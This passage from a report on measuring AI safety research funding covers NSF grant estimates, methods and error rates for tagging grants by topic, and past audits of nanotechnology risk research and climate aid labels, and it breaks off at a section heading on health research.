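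The top of the range is almost 300 times the bottom, so it is barely an estimate. The lower end includes only academics connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and that produced many of the safety charities. The upper end adds academics outside the movement. The analyst settled near the bottom because most of the well-known university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, appeared to get most of their money from Open Philanthropy and similar donors. A tally of charities would already include these groups.

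Someone else had roughly calculated that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as the charities linked to effective altruism, which is a very different conclusion. They argued that universities do an enormous amount of work on transparency, robustness and safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and error without dangerous errors), which adds up even if only a small part of each project helps with the risks from advanced AI. But this figure estimates useful contributions by discounting the money for relevance, while the $1 million is meant to be actual spending on research about those risks, so the two figures could both be right.

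Different definitions can explain most of the gap between FAS's figures and the analyst's. No one seems to have sorted the FAS sample by the narrow definition, but NSF's labelled programme allows a rough estimate. Two of its eleven projects appear to focus on generative AI, and the fourth row below applies that proportion to the general grants.

| What is included | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| All four FAS directions, computing directorate | $34–52m |
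| Without privacy | $34m |
| Robustness and interpretability only | $28m |
| The part of this that resembles the narrow field | about $5m |
| The analyst's best guess for universities | about $1m |

The $5 million is probably too high. A programme named for safety should attract more people worried about advanced AI than a general one, and FAS's last sampled year ended two months before ChatGPT was released, when far fewer academics were working on large language models. Still, the table shows that moving from the broad definition to the narrow one could remove about nine-tenths of the money, even if nobody made a mistake.

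The remaining difference is a matter of evidence, and the $1 million looks too low. At NSF's average of $192,400 a year, it would pay for only about five grants across all the world's universities. The analyst's reasoning also overlooks researchers outside the known safety groups. People tend to hear about a university safety group because it belongs to the network of charities, conferences and fellowships around the field. A professor who uses a machine learning programme's grant to study how to monitor language models may never appear on a list of safety groups. The charities could therefore fund nearly all the listed groups but a smaller share of the research.

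These figures can correct a tally only if both use the same definition of safety research. The 2024 total used the narrow definition, so the matching correction is the $1–5 million, which would raise the total by less than 5%. Using the $24–52 million instead would mostly add work that the tally deliberately excluded. A tally on the broad definition would need a much larger correction, and would need one for every public agency that funds AI research.

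### NSF grants since 2022

NSF's AI budget has changed a good deal since FAS took its sample. NSF puts its fiscal 2025 total at $965.2 million, up 52% from the $635.7 million planned for the year before. If the computing directorate still received about half of that total and still spent 10–15% of its share on trustworthy AI, that spending would be $48–72 million. Both assumptions are uncertain. Safety's share of grants may well have risen, since its share of papers at leading machine learning conferences has risen sharply since 2019. NSF also cautions that its AI total may overlap with other topics, and an agency has a strong incentive to describe borderline projects as AI research when politicians favour the subject.

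Funding for AI rose, but the total number of NSF grants fell. The agency awarded 8,377 grants in fiscal 2025, down 21%, according to a one-page summary of its finances by the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE (2026)).

The administration's fiscal 2027 request to Congress would cut NSF's AI funding by 32% to $655.2 million and the number of new research grants from about 5,800 to 2,100. The computing directorate's budget would fall from $932.7 million to $346.3 million, roughly what it had planned to spend on AI alone in fiscal 2024. The cuts would fall most heavily on general computer science grants, which is where FAS found its robustness and interpretability projects.

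Congress may not agree to the new request. The fiscal 2026 request was for $3.9 billion across the agency, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. That earlier request also included $655.2 million for AI. According to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*, the White House described AI research as "maintained at current levels", which was accurate compared with 2024. Spending then rose, so the same sum a year later was a cut of a third. Analysts who treat a funder's budget request as its spending could get both the amount and the direction of change wrong.

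In spring 2025 NSF began to terminate awards that did not fit its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation, according to E&E News' *Science agency slashes research awards*. Research on bias in AI systems is probably more likely to lose funding this way than research on robustness, so the cuts may have changed the mix of trustworthy AI research that NSF funds as well as the total. Riddle (2025), in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*, reported that a programme applying AI to weather problems, led by the meteorologist Amy McGovern, had also lost its federal money, even though the administration had promised to invest more in AI.

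Tagging depends on award databases, which do not always show when grants have been cancelled or suspended. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks cancelled federal grants, found nineteen new NSF terminations in April and May 2026, but the agency had not updated its own public list since June 2025. Suspensions, such as those affecting researchers at Berkeley, do not appear in the public records because they are not final decisions. Suppose NSF awards $600,000 for a three-year robustness project and ends it after one year, when the group has received $200,000. An analyst who adds up original award amounts will overstate the spending by $400,000. Checking the payments made so far on each tagged grant would avoid this error, but it takes much longer than copying the original amount.

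### Applying the method in Britain

British public funding also mixes labelled and general money, and the general part is growing. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that UKRI's spending on AI research would reach almost £400 million a year by 2030. One of UKRI's six priorities for AI is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". The other five include using AI to transform research, developing skills, and building data and computing infrastructure, and safety researchers could receive money under several of them.

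If the share that FAS found in the United States applied to the whole £400 million, UKRI would be spending £40–60 million a year on trustworthy AI by the end of the decade. This would be close to the £60 million annual budget of the AI Security Institute, the largest labelled item in Britain. But this estimate repeats the error in the American calculation, because the £400 million includes money for purposes that FAS's sample of computer science grants hardly covered. Assuming that each priority gets an equal share, which would give trustworthy AI a sixth of the total, would be no better founded.

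A proper estimate would need a sample of UKRI's own grants, and a change in how the agency presents its budget is about to make that sample harder to choose. Until now UKRI has confirmed a separate budget for each of its research councils, so an analyst could start with the council that funds computer science, much as FAS started with NSF's computing directorate. Times Higher Education reported that UKRI will instead divide its money among four broad "buckets". Because the budget headings will no longer match, anyone comparing years before and after the change would need to select grants by what the researchers proposed to study.

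## How does tagging work, and how often is it wrong?

The Federation of American Scientists tagged NSF's grants by reading 500 abstracts, but reading every abstract is impractical for a whole government. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a Georgetown University study of US research grants, used 235,692 federal grants that began between January 2017 and May 2023. At ten minutes a grant, one person would need about twenty years to read them all. Large portfolios therefore need faster methods, but these make mistakes that matter a great deal for a subject as small as AI safety, where a tag that sorts nearly 98% of the money correctly can still overstate safety spending by 78%.

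### Four ways to tag a project

Funders can tag projects themselves when they record them. They need only a rule for staff to follow, and they know best why they paid for the work. But the rule can leave out a lot of information. For example, the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* reports that national research budgets record each sum under only one objective, which omits a project's secondary aims. Funders may also apply tags too generously, which is why auditors in other fields have rechecked such tags.

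Another option is to ask the researchers, who know the work best. This requires a survey that enough of them answer, and they can also be generous in classifying their own work. The OECD's *Science and new technology development for energy and the environment* describes a 2021 survey of 3,091 researchers, which asked how their work related to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include good health and clean energy. Only 8% said their work was relevant to none of the goals. If AI researchers answered a question about safety as generously, most of the field would count as safety research.

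Keyword tagging searches abstracts for terms on a list. Whoever writes the list controls the result. Anyone with the same list can repeat the work, but different lists give different results. ERNOP (2025), a European network for research on philanthropy, summarises work on six keyword systems for the same UN goals, some precise and others broad. In a test on 26,949 abstracts from the Swiss National Science Foundation, a model that combined several systems did substantially better than any one of them.

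The last option is a classifier, a program that learns from projects people have already marked and then scores the rest. AidData, a research group that tracks development finance, took two years to code about 100,000 aid projects by hand, and says its classifier can now code ten years of data in a day. Some newer language models can also work from a written definition, without marked examples.

It is less clear who controls a classifier. The people who label its training examples have some control, and so do those who set the score an item needs to be tagged. Schoeberl and Dohmen used a commercial database whose owner keeps its classification tool private. In official statistics, a person usually makes the final decision. Del Gallo describes a classifier for an international system of development finance statistics and explains that an authorised user can adjust or reject its proposals,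 which preserves "the official nature of the reporting".

### How the OECD finds AI grants

The best-known attempt to tag AI grants across countries is Fundstat, an OECD project that analyses government research funding grant by grant. Yamashita, Murakami and colleagues (2021) presented the first results in *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects*. They used keywords, but took most of the guesswork out of choosing them. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* sets out the steps:

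1. The team combined two existing lists of AI terms, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one from an earlier research paper.
2. It used a program called word2vec to turn each term into a string of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.
3. It did the same for the words in a collection of AI journals. Words whose numbers were close to those of the original terms became candidates for the list.
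4. It removed candidates that were too ambiguous.
5. It repeated the search and the pruning on the funders' own project descriptions, because grant applicants may not write the way journal authors do.
6. It divided the final list into core terms, which clearly refer to AI, and non-core terms, which can mean something else.

A project counts as AI-related if its abstract contains at least one core term or two non-core terms. "Machine learning" and "computer vision" are core terms. "Neural network" is a non-core term because it can also refer to cells in a brain, so a neuroscience grant that used the phrase would be counted only if its abstract also contained another core or non-core term.

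The team applied this rule to 13 funding streams from eight countries and the European Commission. The AI-related total rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019. The OECD cautions that this overstates growth because some streams had no data for part of the period, and when a stream's data starts partway through, its existing spending is counted as growth. Among the nine streams with data for a long common period, the total rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. That is about 15% a year, only slightly less than the 17% for the full series, although the two periods differ.

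Some of the growth may also come from changes in how applicants described their work, and removing streams cannot correct for this. Fundstat counts projects that apply existing AI tools to another field in a novel way, as well as projects that develop AI, so applicants had more reason to mention machine learning as it became fashionable.

The definition also affects how large each agency's role in AI funding appears. In Fundstat, NSF and NIH together account for more than three-quarters of AI funding over the whole period, and NIH is among the three largest recent funders. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that only 2% of NIH's grants fell into the category they used, "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", compared with 13% of NSF's. They counted grants, whereas the OECD counted money, but much of the difference probably comes from medical projects that use AI. The two studies also give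 different impressions of the trend, as Schoeberl and Dohmen found that AI's share of federal grants stayed at 8–9% from 2017 to 2022, while Fundstat's total was climbing.

The OECD's article gives no precision or recall for the keyword rule, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the $3.6 billion was really for AI research or how much AI research the rule missed.

### A classifier trained on researchers' answers

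Keyword tagging tends to undercount basic research, because a physicist whose work may one day improve solar panels has no reason to mention climate change in an abstract. So for its later work on the UN goals, the OECD instead trained a classifier on what researchers thought their own work was for (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*).

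The OECD matched 2,014 respondents from the 2021 survey to their author profiles in Scopus, a database of scientific publications. This produced 11,719 publications from 2000 to 2021, and the OECD labelled each one with its author's survey answer. The team then trained SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to predict the label from the text. For a new project, the classifier gives a probability for each of the 17 goals and for "none", and the OECD scales these to add up to 100%.

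A classifier trained on researchers' survey answers can pick up connections that a keyword list would miss, but the labels are rough. Each author's answer is applied to all of their publications, nearly six on average, some of which may be 20 years older than the survey. The papers of someone who moved from image compression to AI safety in 2018 would train a similar classifier to label image compression as safety research. Respondents were also generous in calling their work relevant, and the classifier reproduces this, labelling 94% of scientific publications as relevant to at least one goal.

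### Adapting these methods to AI safety

None of these tools tags AI safety. Fundstat's keyword list finds AI of every kind, and the later classifier finds social goals. After the keyword list but before the classifier, *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19* (Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues, 2023) used Fundstat to identify pandemic research. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for measuring AI investment in the EU. The method separates types of spending, such as specialists' pay, training, software and telecommunications equipment, and safety work could fall under several of them.

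The European Union lists the research projects it funds in CORDIS, a public database, and tags them by subject. Software recommends up to five fields for each project from a vocabulary of more than 1,000. CORDIS's *Semi-Automatic Project Classification* warns that the results are only as detailed as that vocabulary, and mentions no field for AI safety. People check only some of the classifications, partly because more than 400 projects arrive each month.

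An analyst would probably have to build a safety tag from scratch, because the Fundstat method relied on journals that publishers had already labelled as AI, and safety research has few journals of its own. The vocabulary of safety research is also unusually ambiguous. Geneticists routinely use "alignment" to mean lining up DNA sequences, and engineers of all kinds write about "robustness" and "control". A rule that accepted any two ambiguous terms would tag a good deal of biology and engineering as safety research.

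The most useful method to copy may come from foreign aid. PARIS21, a partnership that supports statistical systems in developing countries, wanted to find every aid project that paid for statistics, another small subject scattered across a huge database. *Identifying Funding towards Statistics* describes its two-stage method. The analysts began with projects that donors had filed under the code for statistics, added those with words such as "census" in the title, and used a blacklist to remove false matches, including surveys of land mines. They then trained a language model on these projects and used it to score the descriptions of all the others.

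The analysts also needed examples of projects that were not about statistics, but nobody had labelled any. They drew a random sample from the rest of the database, assuming that nearly all of it was irrelevant, and trained a first version of the model. They then added projects that this version had rejected with high confidence, retrained the model and checked some of the examples by hand. The finished model correctly recognised a Dutch-language project, although the analysts had not trained it specifically on Dutch, and gave a score of only 0.0015 to a project that included a census of lions.

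For AI safety, the starting examples could be grants from labelled programmes, but the choice of programme would largely determine what counts as safety research. A classifier trained on NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants, which include stress tests for power systems, would probably tag the grant for image recognition in fog, while one trained on Coefficient Giving's grants probably would not. Both would also be better at finding projects that resemble labelled ones than at finding the safety work a tally misses, which is described in other terms.

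### Projects with more than one aim

Suppose a university receives $1 million to build an AI assistant for hospital staff. It spends $700,000 on making the assistant more capable and $300,000 on finding out when it gives dangerous advice. Under the broad definition of AI safety, an analyst could record this in three ways:

| Rule | Counted as safety |
|---|---|
| All the money of any project with a safety aim | $1,000,000 |
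| All the money, but only if safety is the main aim | $0 |
| The part of the money spent on safety | $300,000 |

Fundstat treats each project as either AI-related or not, so its AI count follows the top rule. National research budgets follow the middle rule. The Federation of American Scientists' two totals for trustworthy AI differ because only one includes partial aims.

The last rule is the most accurate if the split is known, but funders rarely publish one. The OECD instead splits each grant by its classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gave the hospital project a 40% probability for safety and 60% for other aims, $400,000 of its $1 million would count as safety spending. Splitting grants this way makes the topic totals add up to the whole portfolio. If analysts counted the full amount under every aim, a $1 million grant for robustness and interpretability would add $2 million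 to the topic totals.

Even so, the probability that a project concerns safety is different from the share of its budget spent on safety. A classifier might give 40% to a project that spends two-fifths of its money on safety, or to one whose abstract is too vague to classify confidently. Such errors may even out over thousands of projects, but the estimate for any one project is unreliable. A classifier's score can also be far from an ordinary probability. PARIS21's analysts counted a project only if it scored above 0.9994, partly to exclude projects in which data collection was a minor element, and they rejected one that scored 0.999.

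Mixed projects are common, and classifiers are worse at finding them than projects with a single main aim. The OECD found that the main goal accounts for at most 70% of the money in an average project, even with the UN goals combined into broad groups. DEval, Germany's institute for evaluating development aid, trained a classifier to recognise projects that reduce greenhouse gas emissions and tested it on 514 hand-marked examples. According to DEval's *climate-mitigation-classifier*, precision was 75% and recall 85% for projects with climate as their primary aim, but 53% and 66% for those where climate was a significant but secondary aim. On the test set, the classifier would overstate the number of primary projects by about 13% and the number of secondary ones by about 25%. Including projects with partial safety aims would make a total for AI safety spending more complete but less reliable.

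People find these cases hard too. The Research Council of Norway asked two or three case officers to mark each of 559 projects against six environmental categories. For about 20% of the projects, two officers disagreed strongly on at least one category. The council brought in another person to help settle these disagreements, but concluded that many had no obviously correct answer.

### Why a rare subject is easy to overstate

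A hypothetical agency awards 10,000 grants of $100,000 each, or $1 billion in total, and 2% of the money goes to safety research. Tagging correctly marks 80% of the safety money, which is quite good, and wrongly marks only 2% of the rest.

| | Marked as safety | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $16.0m | $4.0m | $20m |
| Other research | $19.6m | $960.4m | $980m |
| Total | $35.6m | $964.4m | $1,000m |

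The tagged total is $35.6 million, or 3.56% of the budget, when the true figure is $20 million. Only 45% of the tagged money is for safety research. Other research is rarely tagged by mistake, but it receives 49 times as much money as safety research, so the wrongly tagged grants total more than the correctly tagged ones.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The tag sorts 97.6% of the money correctly, but an analyst who tagged nothing would sort about 98% correctly, because the subject receives only about 2% of the money. AidData reports accuracy of 85–95% for its classifier, a figure that may be very useful for common subjects such as health but is almost uninformative for a subject this small.

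A precision figure from one set of projects can also be misleading for another. About 17% of DEval's test projects had climate as their primary aim. If the classifier made errors at the same rates in a portfolio where only 2% did, its precision would fall from 75% to about 23%. It is sensible to train a safety classifier on a sample with plenty of safety projects, but users should expect a similar drop when they apply it to a whole agency.

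The size and even the direction of the error depend on how much safety research there is. With the same tag, the results would be:

| True share | Tagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 29% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 45% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 68% |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | 80% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 91% |

The tag overstates safety spending when the true share is below about 9% and understates it above that. A tag like this would therefore overstate spending on the narrow definition, but might be roughly right on the broad one. It also understates growth. If the true share doubled from 2% to 4%, the tagged share would rise by only 44%, from 3.56% to 5.12%.

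Analysts can reduce the problem by making the tag stricter. The Research Council of Norway cared more about reliable totals than about labelling each project correctly, so it tuned its classifier to balance the projects it missed against those it wrongly included. In the example above, a tag that still found 80% of safety money could wrongly mark only about 0.4% of the other money before the total became too high. This balance is correct only for the share of funding that went to safety when it was set, so analysts would need to check it again as safety funding grew.

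### Correcting the total

If the error rates are known, an analyst can work backwards from the tagged share. The marked money consists of the safety money that the tag finds and the other money that it marks by mistake:

tagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false-positive rate is the share of non-safety money that the tag wrongly marks, 2% in the example. Rearranging gives the correction:

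true share = (tagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this is (3.56 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) = 0.02, or 2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The formula needs accurate error rates, which can come only from projects that people have checked by hand. Small mistakes in these rates change the result a lot. Assuming a false-positive rate of 1% gives a corrected total of about $32 million, while assuming 3% gives about $7 million. Even checking 1,000 non-safety grants would leave a margin of error of nearly one percentage point either way on that rate, so the corrected total could be anywhere from $9 million to $31 million.

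The tag is more useful for deciding which grants to read than for producing the total directly. It marks 356 of the 10,000 grants. An analyst could read all of these, find the 160 that are safety research, and then read a random 1,000 of the 9,644 unmarked grants. About four of those would be safety research, which suggests around 40 in the whole unmarked group. The estimate is then 200 grants, or $20 million, with a 95% range of roughly $16–24 million. Reading the same number of grants at random, without the tag, would give a wider range of about $13–27 million.

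Published checks tend to be much smaller. Schoeberl and Dohmen reviewed a random 200 of their grants and judged the database's subject categories reliable enough for their analysis, but published no error rate. AI made up about 8% of all grants, so the sample would have contained around 16 AI projects. If safety made up 2% of the portfolio, a sample that size would contain about four safety projects. The Norwegian council set aside about 56 of its 559 marked projects, or a tenth, for the final test.

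Grants vary in size, so an analyst needs error rates by amount of money as well as by number of projects. PARIS21 dealt with this by manually reviewing the projects in the top 5% by funding. An analyst of safety grants should probably start with the same check.

People who check a sample by hand may disagree, as the Norwegian case officers did. Two people could mark the sample separately, and the analyst could publish the total that follows from each person's answers. If the totals were far apart, the definition would need more work than the classifier.

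### What a tag cannot see

Tagging usually relies on a public summary written by the applicant or funder. CORDIS warns that its suggestions are weaker when it has less information about a project, and a short abstract can easily omit a safety component. The hospital assistant's summary might describe the software and its benefits to patients without mentioning the $300,000 of safety tests. A person reading the same summary would also miss the tests, so the hand-checked sample would not reveal the error.

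Some grants are not in any public database. To count them, the OECD writes a search program that each agency runs on its own records, so confidential descriptions never leave the agency. Because outsiders cannot read these descriptions, the agency's own staff would have to check by hand which projects the program marked correctly.

Even the OECD's collection, Fundstat, is still incomplete. It now combines 22 databases, according to FCT, Portugal's public research funder, which is adding its own. Projects in Fundstat accounted for 58% of the participating countries' official research budgets in 2021, and the OECD warns that the gaps could bias its estimates for particular goals, especially in France and Germany. Applying the safety share of the covered money to the full budget would mean assuming that the missing 42% contains the same proportion of safety research. That would be hard to defend,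 because much of a research budget goes to universities' block grants and government laboratories.

The records are not always comparable either. An entry in Fundstat may be a single project, one partner's part of a project or an entire programme. If a programme is tagged as safety research because its description mentions safety, everything in it counts as safety research.

Projects also change after approval. The group with the fog grant might switch in its second year to studying how to monitor language models, but its original abstract would still describe cameras and bad weather. CORDIS partly allows for this by including summaries of a project's progress in the text it classifies. Where a funder publishes only the abstract from the application, the tag measures what researchers planned to do with the money.

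## What happened when other fields checked such figures?

None of the AI safety totals described so far comes with an independent audit that compares the published figure with the projects behind it. A little-known audit may exist, but people who quote these totals rely on funders' labels or on an analyst's reading of them. Reviewers have checked official figures for research on the risks of nanotechnology and for aid that helps poorer countries deal with climate change. In both cases, funders had labelled projects that did not qualify and left out relevant work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced its institutes' own tallies of spending on each disease with an automated count.

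### Nanotechnology safety

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre. In the 2000s governments spent heavily on developing it and far less on studying whether it was dangerous, much as they do with AI now. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates US agencies' work on nanotechnology, reported that the agencies spent $1.3 billion in fiscal 2006, of which $37.7 million, or 3%, went to research on environmental, health and safety risks. The NNI counted a project only if its "primary purpose" was to understand and address those risks.

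The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal spending for Congress, checked this figure. For *Nanotechnology* (2008), GAO examined all 119 projects reported by the five agencies that provided 96% of the money. Its reviewers read abstracts and grant applications, and discussed doubtful cases with the agencies before deciding.

| Agency | Projects reported | Not mainly about risks | Money reported | Money rejected |
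|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 66 | 20 | $21.1m | $6.4m |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 23 | 2 | $4.3m | $0.1m |
| NIH | 18 | 0 | $5.6m | $0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10 | 0 | $3.6m | $0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2 | 0 | $2.4m | $0 |
| Total | 119 | 22 | $37.0m | $6.5m |

The reviewers rejected 18% of the projects and about the same share of the money, leaving $30.5 million. Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology to filter water, clean up polluted soil or detect toxic gases, so they were about its benefits to health and the environment rather than its risks. Until 2004, agencies could file such projects under "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement". A new classification dropped that category in 2005, so officials moved the projects to the nearest remaining heading, and GAO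 did not accuse the agencies of exaggerating.

A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI, since a project that uses AI to detect computer intrusions can sound like one that protects people from AI. But the 18% cannot be applied directly to AI safety budgets, because the share of money rejected varied widely even within this one review, from nothing at three agencies to 30% at NSF, which has the broadest portfolio.

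GAO also found relevant work that the official total left out. The Food and Drug Administration had no research budget to report, but used its operating funds for 15 projects on the risks of nanomaterials, including one on whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH's work on delivering drugs with nanomaterials also produced information about how toxic the materials are and whether they build up in the body, but NIH recorded that money under other headings because safety was not the main aim. GAO subtracted the $6.5 million but did not add spending on any of this work, so its $30.5 million is a corrected total of labelled spending rather than an estimate of spending on all useful research.

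The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a programme at the Wilson Center in Washington, compiled its own public inventory, which listed more than 200 projects from eight countries or regions (Rejeski, 2006). The spending total depended heavily on how strictly the programme judged relevance. The Wilson Center announced an early figure of about $27 million a year for US government research, compared with an official $39 million. Counting only "highly relevant" research reduced the 2005 total to $11 million.

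Maynard (2008), the project's chief science adviser, gave Congress a figure of $13 million for 2006. The government's research plan put that year's spending at $68 million, according to *Federal nanotech risk research plan still comes up short* (2008), in which the project called only 40% of the listed research highly relevant. With the NNI's $37.7 million and GAO's $30.5 million, there are four totals for the same year, and the largest is about five times the smallest. The $13 million is only 19% of the $68 million. If both figures come from the same list of projects, the less relevant projects were nearly three times as large on average as the highly relevant ones, and counting projects alone would have understated how much of the money went to less relevant research.

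The choice of total could even reverse an international comparison. *Europe spends nearly twice as much as US on nanotech risk research* (2008) reported the project's finding on research mainly about the risks. Twice the project's US figure of $13 million is $26 million, so comparing the European amount with the NNI's $37.7 million would have put the United States ahead.

The problem persisted after GAO's first review. Reported spending on risk research had grown to $90 million by 2010, but for 18% of the projects GAO checked from that year, it was unclear whether they were mainly about risks. Agencies still had no detailed guidance on what to report. An error that remains a constant share of reported spending distorts the total but not the growth rate, so the increase may well have been real.

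Nobody can currently repeat GAO's review for AI safety, because the US federal budget has no AI safety line to check. The NNI's figure, by contrast, was based on a written definition and a list of projects. Also, much of the labelled money for AI safety comes from charities, which GAO's reviews of federal agencies would not cover.

### Climate aid

In foreign aid, donors label every project themselves. Members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor countries, have used "Rio markers" since 1998 to show whether a project serves environmental goals such as limiting climate change. A score of 2 means the goal is the main reason for the project, 1 means it is significant but secondary, and 0 means it is neither. OECD staff check the scores only occasionally.

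Michaelowa and Michaelowa compared the scores with project descriptions in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (working paper 2010, journal article 2011). They searched 636,962 projects from 21 donors between 1995 and 2008 for relevant keywords, read the matches, and rechecked every project where they disagreed with the donor. The marked projects included a "love movie festival" funded by Belgium and work on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo.

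At that time the climate marker officially covered only mitigation, meaning the reduction of greenhouse gas emissions. Many donors also used it for adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of climate change. The results look very different depending on which definition is used:

| | Mitigation only | Mitigation or adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Projects marked by donors | 10,414 | 10,414 |
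| Marked and found relevant | 2,798 | 4,321 |
| Relevant but not marked | 3,254 | 12,238 |
| All relevant projects found | 6,052 | 16,559 |

Under the official definition, 27% of the projects that donors marked as climate work qualified, and donors marked 46% of all the projects that qualified. The total they marked was 72% too high. Under the wider definition, 41% of the marked projects qualified, but donors marked only 26% of all that qualified, so the total was 37% too low.

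These percentages probably understate the donors' accuracy. The table counts 2,867 marked projects as irrelevant because their descriptions were too short to judge. If all of them were relevant, precision on the wider definition would be 69%. Donors had never assessed some of the unmarked projects, and leaving the marker off an adaptation project was correct under the rules at the time.

Donors later gained a separate marker for adaptation. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had given this marker for 2012. They found that 66% did not explicitly target adaptation, and they could not classify another 8%. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion in adaptation aid, and the researchers could confirm only $2.35 billion of it. The ten largest projects were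 worth $1.8 billion together, and the researchers considered eight of them overstated.

This study covered only marked projects, so it could lower the total but not raise it. In *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) used a language model to check unmarked projects too. They trained it on 1,500 projects and applied it to 2.7 million descriptions from 2000 to 2019. The model identified 82,023 climate projects worth $80 billion, and they concluded that the real amounts might be much lower than estimates based on the markers.

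The researchers' own summaries disagree about how much lower the model's estimate was. In Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022), Toetzke put it about 64% below the official figure for 2016–2019, while Egli (2022), in *COP27*, put it around 40% below. Egli also wrote that there were errors in both directions, because donors had failed to count some projects with clear climate relevance.

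### When the check is wrong

The OECD objected that some of the earlier studies relied on public descriptions, which can be very short, and that donors may have had better information when they scored a project. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) measured how much this matters by training a classifier on the judgements that Weikmans and colleagues had made from short descriptions. They then tested it on a sample of 117 projects that experts from the aid charity CARE had assessed using much fuller records. The experts thought donors had overstated 22% of the scores, while the classifier's estimate was 54%.

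The researchers used this difference to correct a larger estimate. For 46,280 marked projects from five large donors between 2010 and 2019, the classifier suggested that donors had overstated 75%. The correction is:

corrected rate = classifier's rate × P(C|W) ÷ P(W|C)

Here P(C|W) is the probability that the experts consider a project overstated if the classifier labels it overstated, and P(W|C) is the probability that the classifier labels it overstated if the experts consider it so. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.43, and 75% × 0.43 is about 32%. The range is wide, from 20% to 48%, because there were so few expert judgements. The formula also assumes that the classifier exaggerates by the same proportion everywhere, which may not be true. Japan's descriptions had a median length of 78 characters, against 315 for the other donors, so some of the over-reporting the classifier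 found there may just reflect a lack of detail.

An error rate of a third is still serious, and some donors found higher rates when they checked their own work. Weikmans and colleagues cite a review of Swedish aid that judged only half of the adaptation scores correct. Outsiders working from summaries probably exaggerated a real problem. Anyone who audits AI safety grants from public abstracts will probably reject too many of them for the same reason, so it would help to read the full applications for at least a sample.

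### Why both errors happen at once

Michaelowa and Michaelowa point out that a government that wants to look active on climate change can mark an existing project as climate-related, which costs almost nothing, while paying for more climate work means cutting something else. They tested whether politics affected the markers by comparing donors between 1995 and 2007. When green parties' share of seats in parliament was one percentage point higher, the share of projects marked as climate-related was about 0.1 percentage points higher, whatever the projects were actually about. Donors marked only 1.6% of all projects, so this is a relative increase of about 6%.

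This evidence only modestly supports the idea that donors respond to incentives. The result was not statistically significant in two of the six versions of the analysis, and none of the models explained more than about 15% of the variation. Countries with more effective bureaucracies overstated less, which suggests that carelessness also played a part. Germanwatch, a German environmental group that checked the adaptation marker, listed hurried coding and unclear definitions as possible causes alongside political motives. Confusion would also explain why so many of the projects that Weikmans and colleagues rejected had some other environmental purpose.

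The incentive grew stronger when donors also began using the markers to report how much climate finance they provide. The markers were never meant to define that amount, but most developed countries now use them as a guide, according to Carbon Brief's *COP29*. In 2009 those countries had promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, so every marked project could help them show progress.

Donors also choose how much of a project's funding to count when climate is a secondary aim, and their choices range from none to all. In 2012, about $2.7 billion of the adaptation money went to projects with adaptation as their principal aim, and $7.4 billion went to projects with it as a secondary aim. The total is $2.7 billion if none of the second amount is counted, $5.7 billion if 40% is counted, and $10.1 billion if all of it is.

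Changes in paperwork can also look like growth. Development Initiatives, an aid research organisation, found that marked aid rose from around $6 billion in 2009, or 7% of the total, to $30 billion, or 26%. Its *Climate finance* explains that the amount of aid donors assessed for climate relevance also changed greatly over that period. A project that nobody has assessed cannot receive a marker, so some of the increase may have come from donors assessing more projects.

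Officials still have little reason to look for relevant work elsewhere. An official who labels a project in their own programme generously can take credit for it immediately. Finding a safety study in another department's operating budget takes effort, and that department may get the credit. This is probably why under-counting persists despite over-labelling, even when a government wants the largest possible total.

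The proposed target of spending a third of AI research budgets on safety would create much the same incentive as the $100 billion promise did. Suppose an agency with a $100 million AI budget spends $8 million on safety. It could reach the target by relabelling $25 million of its existing work on accuracy and reliability as safety.

At present, however, there are reasons both to overuse the AI safety label and to avoid it. The US administration prefers "security" and "resilience" in its recent documents, so a federal agency may have reasons to avoid the word "safety" even for projects that deserve it. Charities set up to reduce catastrophic risks have less reason to apply the label too broadly than a government with a public promise to keep. Researchers who apply to these charities have more reason to do so, since describing ordinary machine learning as safety work may win them a grant. The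 climate figures therefore suggest how a spending target could distort AI safety totals, but they don't indicate how wrong today's totals are.

### Health research and the automated count

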